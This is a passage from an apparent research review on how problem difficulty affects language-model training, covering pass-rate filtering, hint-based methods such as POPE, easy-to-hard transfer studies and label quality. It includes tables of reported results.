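If a problem has a 5% pass rate, all its samples will fail 66% of the time when 8 are drawn and 19% of the time when 32 are drawn.

Skipping such a group loses little, because it would not have changed the model. Permanently removing the problem from the dataset can lose much more. If this problem comes up ten times during training, with 8 samples each time, the model has a 98% chance of producing at least one right answer, even if its pass rate never improves. A developer who drops the problem after the first group of failures loses the chance to train on a later success.

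Filtering by pass rate can remove many problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 tries at each problem in a common math training set, and it found a right answer to fewer than half of the problems. As training goes on, problems also drop out because they have become too easy. Liu and colleagues found that after DAPO training, the share of training problems that models answered correctly every time rose from 0% to 8.7% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 21.3% for a 7-billion one and 74.8% for a 32-billion one.

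### Opposite results on hard problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, recommend spending a limited budget on the hardest problems. They estimated the pass rate of each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from five sampled answers. They then used GRPO to train models on the easiest 10% of the problems, the hardest 10% or a random 10%, with the same number of training steps. The abstract reports gains of up to 47% from hard problems. The table gives the gains on GSM8K in percentage points and the share of training steps that had a mixed group.

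| Model | Gain, easiest | Gain, random | Gain, hardest | Mixed groups, easiest | Mixed groups, random | Mixed groups, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 3.7% | 19.0% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 7.8% | 18.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 6.6% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 20.9% | 39.3% | 55.2% |

Training on the hardest problems worked best for every model, but it beat random selection by only 1 to 5 points. Most of the difference between hard and easy problems arose because three of the models soon answered the easiest problems perfectly and learned little from them. Llama, the weakest model at the start, still produced groups of answers with both right and wrong ones in a fifth of its training steps on easy problems, and it learned nearly as much from easy problems as from hard ones.

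Pikus and colleagues also tested filtering more directly. They split the problems at a pass rate of 25% and trained on the problems below it, the problems above it, or all of them. These are the resulting accuracies on GSM8K.

| Training problems | Phi-4 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 77% | 85% |
| Pass rate below 25% | 92% | 84% | 86% |
| Pass rate of 25% or more | 80% | 70% | 72% |

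Dropping the hard problems lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points, and dropping the easier ones raised it. On a second task, tracking where objects end up after a series of swaps, the choice of which problems to drop made less difference, and Qwen3-8B did best when trained on all the problems.

Some of the other evidence is weak because it comes from so few problems. The swapping task had 250 problems, half of them for training, so the hardest 10% was about a dozen problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on a much harder competition, AIME 2025, only when it was trained on hard problems. That test had 15 questions, and the model solved six within eight tries, compared with five before training.

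*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (Yadav, Yadav and Goyal, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with smaller models and harder problems. The study trained 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a set of competition problems that its creators sorted into five difficulty levels. Leaving out levels 4 and 5 raised overall accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% for the smallest model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the middle one, and made almost no difference for the largest (47.0% and 46.9%).

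The smaller models even did better on the kinds of problems that the filter had removed. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.0% on level 4 after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all levels. On level 5, the scores were 14.9% and 12.5%. Training on levels 1 to 3 took about 45% as many steps as training on all levels. A random subset of all five levels, equal in size to levels 1 to 3, gave worse results than the full dataset, so the shorter training does not explain the gain.

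Yadav and colleagues suggest that problems beyond a model's capacity add noise to its updates. But under plain GRPO, a problem that the model never solves contributes nothing to the update. The noise would have to come from problems the model occasionally solves, where a lucky guess gets a large advantage, or from parts of the reward other than correctness. Their reward also scored formatting, so a group of wrong answers could still produce an update that taught the model only about format. They also gave larger rewards for correct answers at higher difficulty levels, so the full dataset differed from the easy subset in its rewards as well as its problems.

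The two studies measured difficulty differently, one by MATH level, which is the same for every model, and the other by pass rate, which depends on the model. The mixed groups show that models with 4 to 14 billion parameters could solve many of the hardest GSM8K problems at least sometimes, while a model with 0.5 billion probably couldn't solve much of level 5. Yadav and colleagues also trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole model, although a full-training check on the smallest model gave similar results. They expect the trend to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more, which fits the finding from preference training that larger models could use more of the hard pairs.

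Both results are consistent with the simple explanation that models learn most from problems they sometimes solve. Those are the hard problems for a strong model on grade-school math and the easy ones for a weak model on competition math. In Pikus and colleagues' experiments, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66), though mixed groups may not be enough to produce gains.

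### Hard problems that models were slow to learn

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that many problems stayed hard even when GRPO had right answers to learn from. They called a problem hard if the model's initial pass rate was below 10%. They called a hard problem unlearnable if at least one answer earned a reward during training but the pass rate over 32 samples was still below 10% afterward. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted only problems that qualified in every run.

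By this definition, 30.2% of hard problems were unlearnable for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 21.9% for Llama-3.2-3B and 16.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. The models consistently learned a similar share, between 14% and 32%. For most of the remaining problems, the model never produced a right answer in at least one run.

Chen and colleagues tried several fixes, but none closed the gap between unlearnable and learnable problems. They gave every group exactly one right answer and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier right answers when the model produced none. They also sampled 64 answers per problem, trained the model to imitate right answers from another model, and loosened the limits that GRPO places on each update.

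They also had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into subproblems. The model learned the subproblems quickly, but this helped little with the originals.

Some of the right answers were not good examples. In one problem, the model was asked to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The left side is twice the larger of x + y and z, so the region is a triangle of area 8 extended to a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model instead described a square with an area of 256, multiplied by one-eighth for no valid reason, and also got 32. The grader checks only the final answer, so this solution earned full reward.

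GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind right answers much lower for unlearnable problems than for learnable ones, and the gap grew during training. If most of the rare right answers to a problem are reached by accident, dropping the problem loses little good evidence, and keeping it may reinforce bad reasoning.

Chen and colleagues' main explanation is that the model represents the unlearnable problems poorly. For each problem, they calculated the gradient from its correct answers, which is the direction in which those answers would change the model. Easy problems had similar gradients, while each unlearnable problem had a gradient unlike the others. Progress on other problems would therefore do little for an unlearnable one. Two models given extra training on 20 billion tokens of text before reinforcement learning had more similar gradients on hard problems, which suggests that better preparation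 could help.

### How reliable difficulty labels are

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 1,023 MATH problems and five training runs. The model did improve on the problems that Chen and colleagues had labeled unlearnable. Average reward on them rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps (confidence interval 0.026 to 0.059), about a third of the 0.112 rise on the learnable hard problems. On the easy problems it rose by 0.380. Chakma and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, a fifth of the original limit, so the exact rates may not carry over.

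The list of unlearnable problems was much less stable than the slow learning. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time in 128 samples. The original rule excludes a problem if at least one training run produces no right answer to it. Applied to all five runs, this rule removed 218 problems and left 74. When they excluded a problem only if all five runs produced no right answer, 228 remained. Using a single run left between 145 and 150.

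Combining more runs under the original rule shrinks the list even if the problems stay the same. A problem with a 30% chance of getting no right answer in a run has a 17% chance of staying on the list after five runs (0.7⁵). The rule also removes problems that the model can solve but missed by chance. Of the 218 problems removed as unrewarded, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 samples.

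Much of the instability comes from sampling. Let q be the chance that a problem counts as hard, meaning that at most 10% of N sampled answers are right. With 8 samples, only a problem with no right answers meets this standard. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% then counts as hard 66% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 20% does so 17% of the time. Two separate evaluations both select a problem with probability q², and at least one selects it with probability 2q − q². The expected agreement between the two lists is therefore

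agreement = Σ q² / Σ (2q − q²),

where the sums run over all problems. A value of 1 means that the lists are identical. Chakma and colleagues estimated the spread of true pass rates in their data and used this formula to predict the agreement for different numbers of samples.

| Samples per problem | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.84 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
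| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

They recorded the predictions for 40 and 64 samples before collecting the answers, and the measured agreement was slightly higher than predicted, at 0.85 and 0.87. The last two rows lie beyond the range they measured. The numbers also depend on the model and the data, because labels are least reliable where many problems lie close to the threshold.

Testing the same model twice with 32 samples per problem produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models. Pooling the samples improves agreement, which was 0.88 with one estimate from 128 samples but 0.79 with four estimates from 32 samples each, where a problem counted as hard only if all four agreed.

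The evidence from gradients also depends partly on sample size. Easy problems had a median of 65 right answers to average over and unlearnable ones had 8, so the gradient estimates for unlearnable problems were noisier and less similar to one another. Gradients for easy problems were originally 2.3 times as similar to one another as those for unlearnable problems, but the ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used 11 right answers for every problem. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had that many right answers, and these were presumably the easier ones, so the ratio for the full set is uncertain.

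A shortage of mixed groups does not fully explain the slow learning either. Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable ones. But 22% of the unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

An unreliable filter does not necessarily produce a worse model. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two similar difficulty filters, which removed about 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. After five runs with each filter, the models were less than one percentage point apart on held-out problems. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so it does not prove that the filters are equivalent, but it suggests that a developer can remove a fair amount of signal without a large drop in average accuracy. This tolerance for filtering errors could explain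 how Pikus and colleagues got good results from five samples per problem. With so few samples, many difficulty labels must have been wrong, but the selected problems were still harder on average.

### Hints and partial solutions

A developer can keep a problem that the model cannot solve and make it easier during training. Many training sets include written solutions, and showing the model the beginning of one can lead to some successful attempts in a group that would otherwise all fail.

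Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, gives the model the opening of a solution as a hint. It uses the shortest opening that leads the model to at least one right answer. If none works, it uses a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without hints, and it always writes the rest of the answer itself.

The test of POPE used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 problems, each of which the model had failed 128 times in a row. The table shows how often a single answer was right on these training problems and on two math competitions.

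| Training problems | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with hints | 14.0% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Ordinary training without hints raised accuracy on the hard problems from 0.6% to 13.6%, so a filter that discarded them as impossible would have discarded many that the model could learn. A run of 128 failures is weaker evidence of impossibility than it seems, because a problem with a true pass rate of 2.3% produces one about 5% of the time.

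When the model trained on hard problems alone, hints helped only a little more on single answers. They helped more when the model had 16 tries per problem, raising the share of problems it solved at least once from 32.9% to 42.5%.

Hints had the largest effect on the mixed dataset. Adding 1,000 easy problems improved the competition results but reduced accuracy on the hard problems to 2.2%, and hints brought it back up to 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference, in which updates favor problems the model already solves and slow its progress on the rest. A pass-rate filter that removed easy problems would reduce this interference but would also lose the 12-point gain on AIME.

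When the model was trained to copy the full written solutions, its accuracy reached only 2.0% on the hard problems and fell to 33.9% on AIME. Qu and colleagues explain that people write solutions in a style very different from the model's own reasoning, and that imitating the solutions disrupts it. A correct solution to a hard problem can therefore be a useful hint even if it is a poor training target.

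What the model learns with a hint also has to carry over to the problem without the hint. Qu and colleagues believe this happens because the model often goes back over the steps in the hint and so practices reaching them. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating any part of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) criticizes methods like POPE for training the model to answer well when it sees a hint, since users will not provide one. In the paper's tests on hard MATH problems, an untrained model's average reward rose from 0.091 with no hint to 0.790 when it was shown the whole solution. This increase measures how many more right answers hints can supply for training, but not what the model learns from them.

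Their correction multiplies the influence of each answer by

P(answer | problem) / P(answer | problem and hint).

The correction gives full weight to an answer that the model would have been just as likely to write without the hint, and much less weight to one that copies the hint. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a hint. The average weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for right answers and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for wrong ones. In this idealized case, the expected update is the same as it would be without hints, so the correction removes the bias but also most of the credit for right answers that the model could not have found alone. The actual method only approximates this, because it applies the ratio to one token at a time and limits the ratio's size.

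Agrawal and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 595 MATH problems that the 7-billion-parameter model had failed 64 times in a row. The table compares ordinary GRPO, their own version of POPE, and the main version of their method. The benchmark figures are average single-answer accuracies on three sets of math problems.

| Model | Benchmarks: GRPO | Benchmarks: POPE | Benchmarks: Off-Context | Hard training problems: GRPO | Hard training problems: POPE | Hard training problems: Off-Context |
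|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 3B | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5B | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The corrected method did best on the benchmarks at every size, but the results for the two smaller models come from single runs, and the advantage disappeared when the models had 16 tries per problem. Agrawal and colleagues argue that small models cannot transfer what they learn from uncorrected hints, because methods that use them fell below ordinary GRPO. Two other methods they tested did, but POPE stayed above GRPO in average single-answer accuracy at all three sizes. POPE also did better on the hard training problems, by a wide margin for the 3-billion-parameter model, so a developer who wants the model to solve those problems might prefer the uncorrected hints.

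Hints can also come from a stronger model. In Lee, Lu and colleagues' *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter teacher helps students with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters on questions they answer correctly less than half the time. Some prompts show a correct answer from the teacher and one of the student's wrong answers, without labeling either. Others list the student's wrong answers and label them as wrong. Each hard question stays in a buffer for more practice until the student answers it correctly at least half the time or newer questions push it out.

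Part of the benefit came from returning to the hard questions. On 16 tests that combine images and text, the smallest student averaged 41.0% before training and 43.8% after GRPO. Adding the buffer raised this to 45.5%, and adding the two kinds of prompts raised it to 50.3%. For the 2-billion-parameter student, the corresponding scores were 56.8%, 58.7%, 59.2% and 62.0%. The total gain shrank from 9.3 points for the smallest student to 2.8 for the largest. Small models may gain the most from hard questions when they get help, although Yadav and colleagues found that small models trained without help do better if such questions are left out.

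### Learning from groups with identical grades

Some methods try to learn from an all-right or all-wrong group as it is. The simplest adds an imaginary wrong answer to an all-right group. In a group of 16 right answers, each then gets an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy on four math benchmarks from 30.7% to 32.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model but had no effect on a 7-billion-parameter one.

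Their main method is instead to look for real mistakes by raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, on problems that the model has already answered perfectly. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced the share of problems that the 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly every time from 74.8% to 34.8%. Training this way improved the average score from 30.7% to 31.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 41.8% to 42.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They did not train the largest model this way, although it had the most problems to recover.

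On problems where every answer has the same grade, RL-ZVP, a method from 2025, uses entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token) to decide how much each token in an answer should count. It gives more credit to high-entropy tokens in right answers, on the theory that the model made a real decision at those points.

In *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that entropy measures uncertainty, not correctness. A model's uncertainty can come from having two good approaches or from having no workable one. They point out that other researchers have instead rewarded low-entropy tokens.

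They also reran RL-ZVP on two models and tested it on four sets of math problems and three tests of other subjects, with 16 tries per question.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen3-4B-Base, average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| DAPO | 63.8% | 71.6% |
| RL-ZVP | 60.7% | 70.4% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 70.2% | 77.0% |

RL-ZVP scored below GRPO on the first model and above it on the second. On both models it scored below DAPO, which discards the groups that RL-ZVP tries to use. On the first model, RL-ZVP and GRPO both averaged 61.0% in math, so RL-ZVP fell behind only in the other subjects. The comparison has limits because Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and most of the scores come from single runs. AIME also has only 30 questions a year, so one more right answer raises a score by 3.3 points.

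Their own method compares the probability of each token with and without the reference answer in view:

δ = log(P(token | problem and reference) / P(token | problem)).

If the reference raises a token's probability from 10% to 40%, δ is 1.39, and if the reference lowers it from 10% to 1%, δ is −2.30. When all the answers in a group have the same grade, δ replaces the missing advantage, so the model can learn which steps to avoid even from a group where every answer is wrong.

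To test this signal, Xu and colleagues let the model continue from tokens with different values of δ. Accuracy was about 57% at neutral tokens but fell to about 48% after tokens that the reference made ten times less likely. Tokens that the reference made more likely did not raise accuracy above the neutral level. The signal is therefore better at finding wrong steps than good ones. Like the hints in POPE, it requires a reference answer that the model can use.

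## Training on easy questions to answer hard ones

Hints and partial solutions would be unnecessary if models could learn to answer hard questions by training on easy ones. A situation filter that dropped every hard question would then do little harm, even if it discarded many correct labels. Several research groups have tested this on language models, and their results conflict.

### How much of the gap easy examples close

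Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave language models either easy or hard examples and then tested them on hard questions. They measured the share of the gap that the easy examples recovered:

share recovered = (accuracy after easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy after hard examples − accuracy with none).

If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples produce 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do.

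The study used seven measures of hardness. Six are about difficulty for people: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is based on the loss of smaller models. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, but by almost every measure, models did worse on harder questions.

In the main tests, the researchers put eight or ten examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from 2023, without changing the model. They also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal representations and a small set of weights added to the model, using 160 examples for each. The table shows the results for examples in the prompt.

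| Test questions | Easy examples | Hard examples and test | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| Science and math (MMLU) | High school | College | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |
| Trivia (StrategyQA) | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |

Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples usually recover 70% to 100% of the gap. The estimates fall in that range, but only the one for school science is precise. The others are uncertain partly because the hard test sets are small and partly because the gap can be small. Across all the MMLU questions, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%. With a gap of that size, a one-point error in the accuracy after easy examples changes the share recovered by about 12 percentage points.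 When the test included questions of every level, the intervals were narrower and the estimates ranged from 87% to 100%.

Ten examples can't teach a model college physics. The researchers think the examples lead the model to use knowledge it already has from pretraining, and that this works about equally well at any level of difficulty. If so, the labels on hard questions had little to add. The models may also have seen some of the test questions during pretraining, which the researchers could not check.

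Easier examples helped less. On the college questions, Llama-2-70B recovered 97% of the gap after high-school examples, 74% after eighth-grade ones and 57% after third-grade ones.

### When hard labels are noisier and more expensive

Hase and colleagues also argue that a developer who cares only about hard questions may do better to collect easy ones. They trained linear classifiers on Llama-2-70B's representations, using either easy or hard questions. They assumed a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so the same budget buys 40 easy labels or 20 hard ones. The easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not.

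For the noise comparison, the researchers used equal numbers of easy and hard MMLU questions and made the hard labels wrong twice as often. The easy labels were the better choice once 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Those error rates are plausible for difficult subjects. The researchers cite estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of MMLU questions and at most 72% of the difficult questions in a graduate-level science test. Their cost ratio has less support. They base it on MMLU having 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones, but those counts don't show how much each question cost to write or label.

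Both comparisons are about which labels to buy. A developer deciding whether to filter a dataset has already paid for the hard labels, so their cost no longer matters. The developer is also choosing between keeping only the easy questions and keeping both kinds, and neither comparison tested keeping both.

### Ten levels of difficulty

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found much less transfer. The researchers collected answers from 4,354 to 5,870 language models on each of six question sets, including ARC, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated each question's difficulty with the simplest item response model, treating the language models as the test-takers, and sorted each set into ten equal levels. They then fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.

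Training on one difficulty level helped most on neighboring levels and less on more distant ones. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest level did well on other easy levels but much worse from about the middle of the scale upward. Training on hard questions also transferred poorly to easy ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest levels did worse on easy questions than they had before training. The pattern was similar for models of every size tested, although on GSM8K training transferred moderately well across levels for the Qwen models and hardly at all for the Llama models.

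The researchers give three reasons why earlier studies found more transfer. First, those studies often measured difficulty for people, which correlates poorly with difficulty for models. The best correlations were 0.56, for answer length on competition math problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K. On the competition problems, the correlation with the number of steps was −0.08. The hardest tenth of questions for models included a third-grade question about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving, while a college question about classifying an enzyme was among the easiest. Second, earlier studies divided questions into only two or three groups, which hides what happens across larger gaps. Third, they covered fewer kinds of task.

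However, Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* compared training on one level with no training. On ARC, training on any level made almost no difference, so by this measure easy questions were about as useful as hard ones. The study also leaves out each model's score on the level it was trained on, so it can't show how much a model would gain on the hardest questions by training on others just as hard.

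The two studies also started from different kinds of models. Llama-2-70B was a base model, with no training in following instructions, so a few examples could help it use what it knew. The later study used models already trained to follow instructions, so easy examples may have had less to bring out. Its training sets were also small. A tenth of ARC is 117 questions and a tenth of MMLU-Pro is about 1,200, and full fine-tuning on so few examples can damage a model's existing abilities.

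Training on only easy or only hard questions did not improve results consistently across all difficulty levels, which suggests keeping a mixture. *Revisiting Generalization* did not train models on mixtures, but *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) did, using a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Students trained only on grade-school math or only on very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a wide range of difficulty.

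### Learning to follow a glossary

The clearest evidence for training on hard examples comes from machine translation. Clients often want particular terms in a translation. Spanish-speaking programmers, for example, say "pull request" in English, but a translation system may produce "solicitud de extracción". Liao and Melero (2026), in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use the terms in a glossary supplied with the text.

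They first had an earlier version of the model translate each training sentence without the glossary. An example counted as easy if the translation contained every required term, and hard if it missed at least one. They then trained the model six times on 76,000 glossary examples, changing only the share of hard ones. The easy and hard examples had passed the same checks for quality and meaning, and the rest of the training data stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of required terms that each model used when translating from English.

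| Hard examples | Into German | Into Spanish | Into Russian | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 80.1% | 70.5% | 78.7% |
| 25% | 90.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 86.7% |
| 50% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 79.6% | 86.3% |
| Random sample | 93.0% | 88.3% | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 75% | 93.0% | 89.9% | 84.3% | 89.2% |
| All | 92.3% | 90.9% | 86.2% | 89.9% |

Replacing all the easy examples with hard ones raised term accuracy by 11.2 points (95% interval 9.5 to 12.8), and replacing a quarter of them gave 71% of that gain. General translation quality did not fall. The gain was largest for Russian, which did not appear in the glossary examples, so the model had learned to check the glossary, not just a list of terms. Easy examples can't teach this habit because a model that ignores the glossary also gets them right.

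Training on only hard examples scored 1.3 points higher than training on a random sample. Liao and Melero call this difference significant (p = 0.003), but their test accounts only for the choice of test sentences, not for variation between training runs. That variation may be larger than 1.3 points, since the random sample scored 2.2 points higher than a mixture with exactly 50% hard examples, even though by their counts about 52% of the random sample should have been hard. The loss from filtering out hard examples is much clearer, because training on only easy ones scored 9.8 points below the random sample.

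This experiment was unusually favorable to hard examples. The difficulty score depends on the recorded term, so the method is a choice filter. It favors labels that conflict with the model's predictions, so it would also select wrong labels if the data contained them. Here the labels were clean, and a glossary leaves little doubt about which term is right. The task was also narrow because the model had to learn only one habit, and all the glossary examples came from texts about medicines.

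### Whether the skill is already in the model

The college questions and the glossary task differ in what each model could do before training. Llama-2-70B had probably learned much of the science already and needed only a prompt to use it. The translation model could produce the required terms but did not look them up by default, and only the hard examples required it to.

Models can also lack a skill altogether. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on physics problems at three levels of difficulty. The easy and medium problems required a single result and included some guidance, while the hard ones had several steps and little guidance. A program checked the answers.

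Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the easy problems raised accuracy on the medium problems from 26.7% to 45.4%, while fine-tuning on the medium problems raised it only to 40.0%. Removing the stronger model's wrong solutions beforehand may have left fewer examples at the medium level. On problems adapted from textbooks and research papers, however, the models trained on medium problems or on all three levels improved the most.

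Accuracy on the hard problems stayed close to zero whatever the model trained on. Reinforcement learning on the easy problems raised it from 0.3% to 1.2%, and fine-tuning on the hard problems did not help noticeably either. Filtering out the hard problems would have barely lowered this model's accuracy on hard problems, because the model could not learn from them.

Better preparation before reinforcement learning can change this. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems whose difficulty depends on the number of operations. Reinforcement learning helped most when pretraining had included a modest share of moderately hard problems. When 20% of the pretraining problems had 7 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning added more than 22 percentage points to the share of problems with 15 to 20 operations that the model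 could solve within 128 tries. The gain was smaller when pretraining had covered the moderately hard problems well. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore suggests choosing data for the stage before reinforcement learning by whether they supply skills the model will need later.

A developer can also turn a hard problem into an easier version. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems for which a model could not produce any correct reasoning and added answer choices or turned them into fill-in-the-blank questions. The model then trained on its correct solutions to these versions. It solved 11.1% of the original problems after training with four choices, 15.5% with ten choices and 18.9% with blanks. The test used the same problems as the training, so the model may have memorized some answers, though it stayed fairly accurate on a separate set of math problems.

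### The size of the gap and of the dataset

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation for many of the conflicting results. They fine-tuned math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 128,000 worked solutions, and measured difficulty by solution length. For any number of examples, medium difficulty worked best. The best difficulty rose with the number of examples, and the stronger model could use harder examples than the weaker one. The same pattern appeared when they measured difficulty by loss or by another model's pass rate.

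In tests on a set of 94,000 problems, removing the hardest 10% improved accuracy when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was large. Removing the easiest 10% had little benefit in small sets but helped in large ones. The theory of data pruning for image recognition predicts a similar pattern.

To find out why, Liu and colleagues trained a model on artificial problems with a controlled number of operations. After training on easy problems, it did better on easy tests and worse on hard ones. After training on a small set of very hard problems, it did worse at every level, even though it had learned to fit the training examples. They relate these two failures to a standard bound from learning theory, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

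test loss ≤ training loss + C√((KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C × TV.

Here, n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss. KL measures how far training moves the model from its pretrained state, and TV measures how much the training questions differ from the test questions, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If KL is large, using a hundred times as many examples makes the square-root term about ten times smaller but does not change the last term. If the test is hard, training only on easy questions leaves a large TV, which adding more easy questions can't reduce. Training on hard questions reduces TV, but it may require a larger change to the model and therefore more examples. The bound does not prove that harder questions require a larger change, and the researchers present this as an interpretation.

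On this account, the small training sets in *Revisiting Generalization* could explain why training on hard questions sometimes lowered scores. The account also suggests that dropping hard examples will do more harm as models and datasets grow. Most of the models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading ones, so their results probably overstate how often easy data are enough.

Questions can also differ in ways that a difficulty score misses. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems. Transfer to the same kind of procedure in a different form was close to zero or negative. If all the examples of one kind in a dataset are hard, a difficulty filter may remove something that easy examples can't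 replace.

### Label quality at the hard end

Wrong labels don't explain the weak transfer in *Revisiting Generalization*. When the researchers checked the hardest level of GSM8K by hand, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of the total. In other datasets, label quality can determine whether hard examples help.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training on problems whose answers are easy to check with training on problems whose answers are hard to check, which are not always the hardest to solve. When a program with fixed rules graded the answers during reinforcement learning, models trained on easy-to-check problems scored 39.6% and those trained on hard-to-check ones scored 35.7%. When a language model graded the answers instead, the easy-to-check group scored 41.2% and the hard-to-check group 43.4%. A developer who had only the first grader would have concluded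 that the hard-to-check problems were bad training data, when the grading caused much of the shortfall.

In other cases, it is less clear why leaving out hard examples helps. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) fine-tuned a model that takes images and text as input. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the training data, but leaving them out improved accuracy on unfamiliar test data. They had produced much larger updates to the model than the other examples. Like a high loss, large updates can come from wrong labels or from correct labels on difficult examples.

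These comparisons require someone to know the right answers to the hard questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses using AI systems for safety research, including on tasks where nobody reliably knows the right answers and people's judgment of the results can be systematically wrong. One proposal is to train a system on a related task that is easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing new ones. But if people can't judge the new tests, they can't measure whether the skill has transferred.

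A developer who drops hard questions because their labels are unreliable can't use those labels to measure what the filter lost. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such cases with tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, or with finished research that is too recent for the model to have seen. A developer could likewise pay experts to label a small sample of the hard questions, and use that sample to compare models trained with and without the remaining hard questions.

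## Situations that mislead the labeler

Errors in traps tend to go in the same direction, unlike errors in near-boundary cases, so adding more labels does not cancel them out. If each labeler has a 40% chance of avoiding a trap, the majority of five labelers is right 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

### When most labelers are fooled

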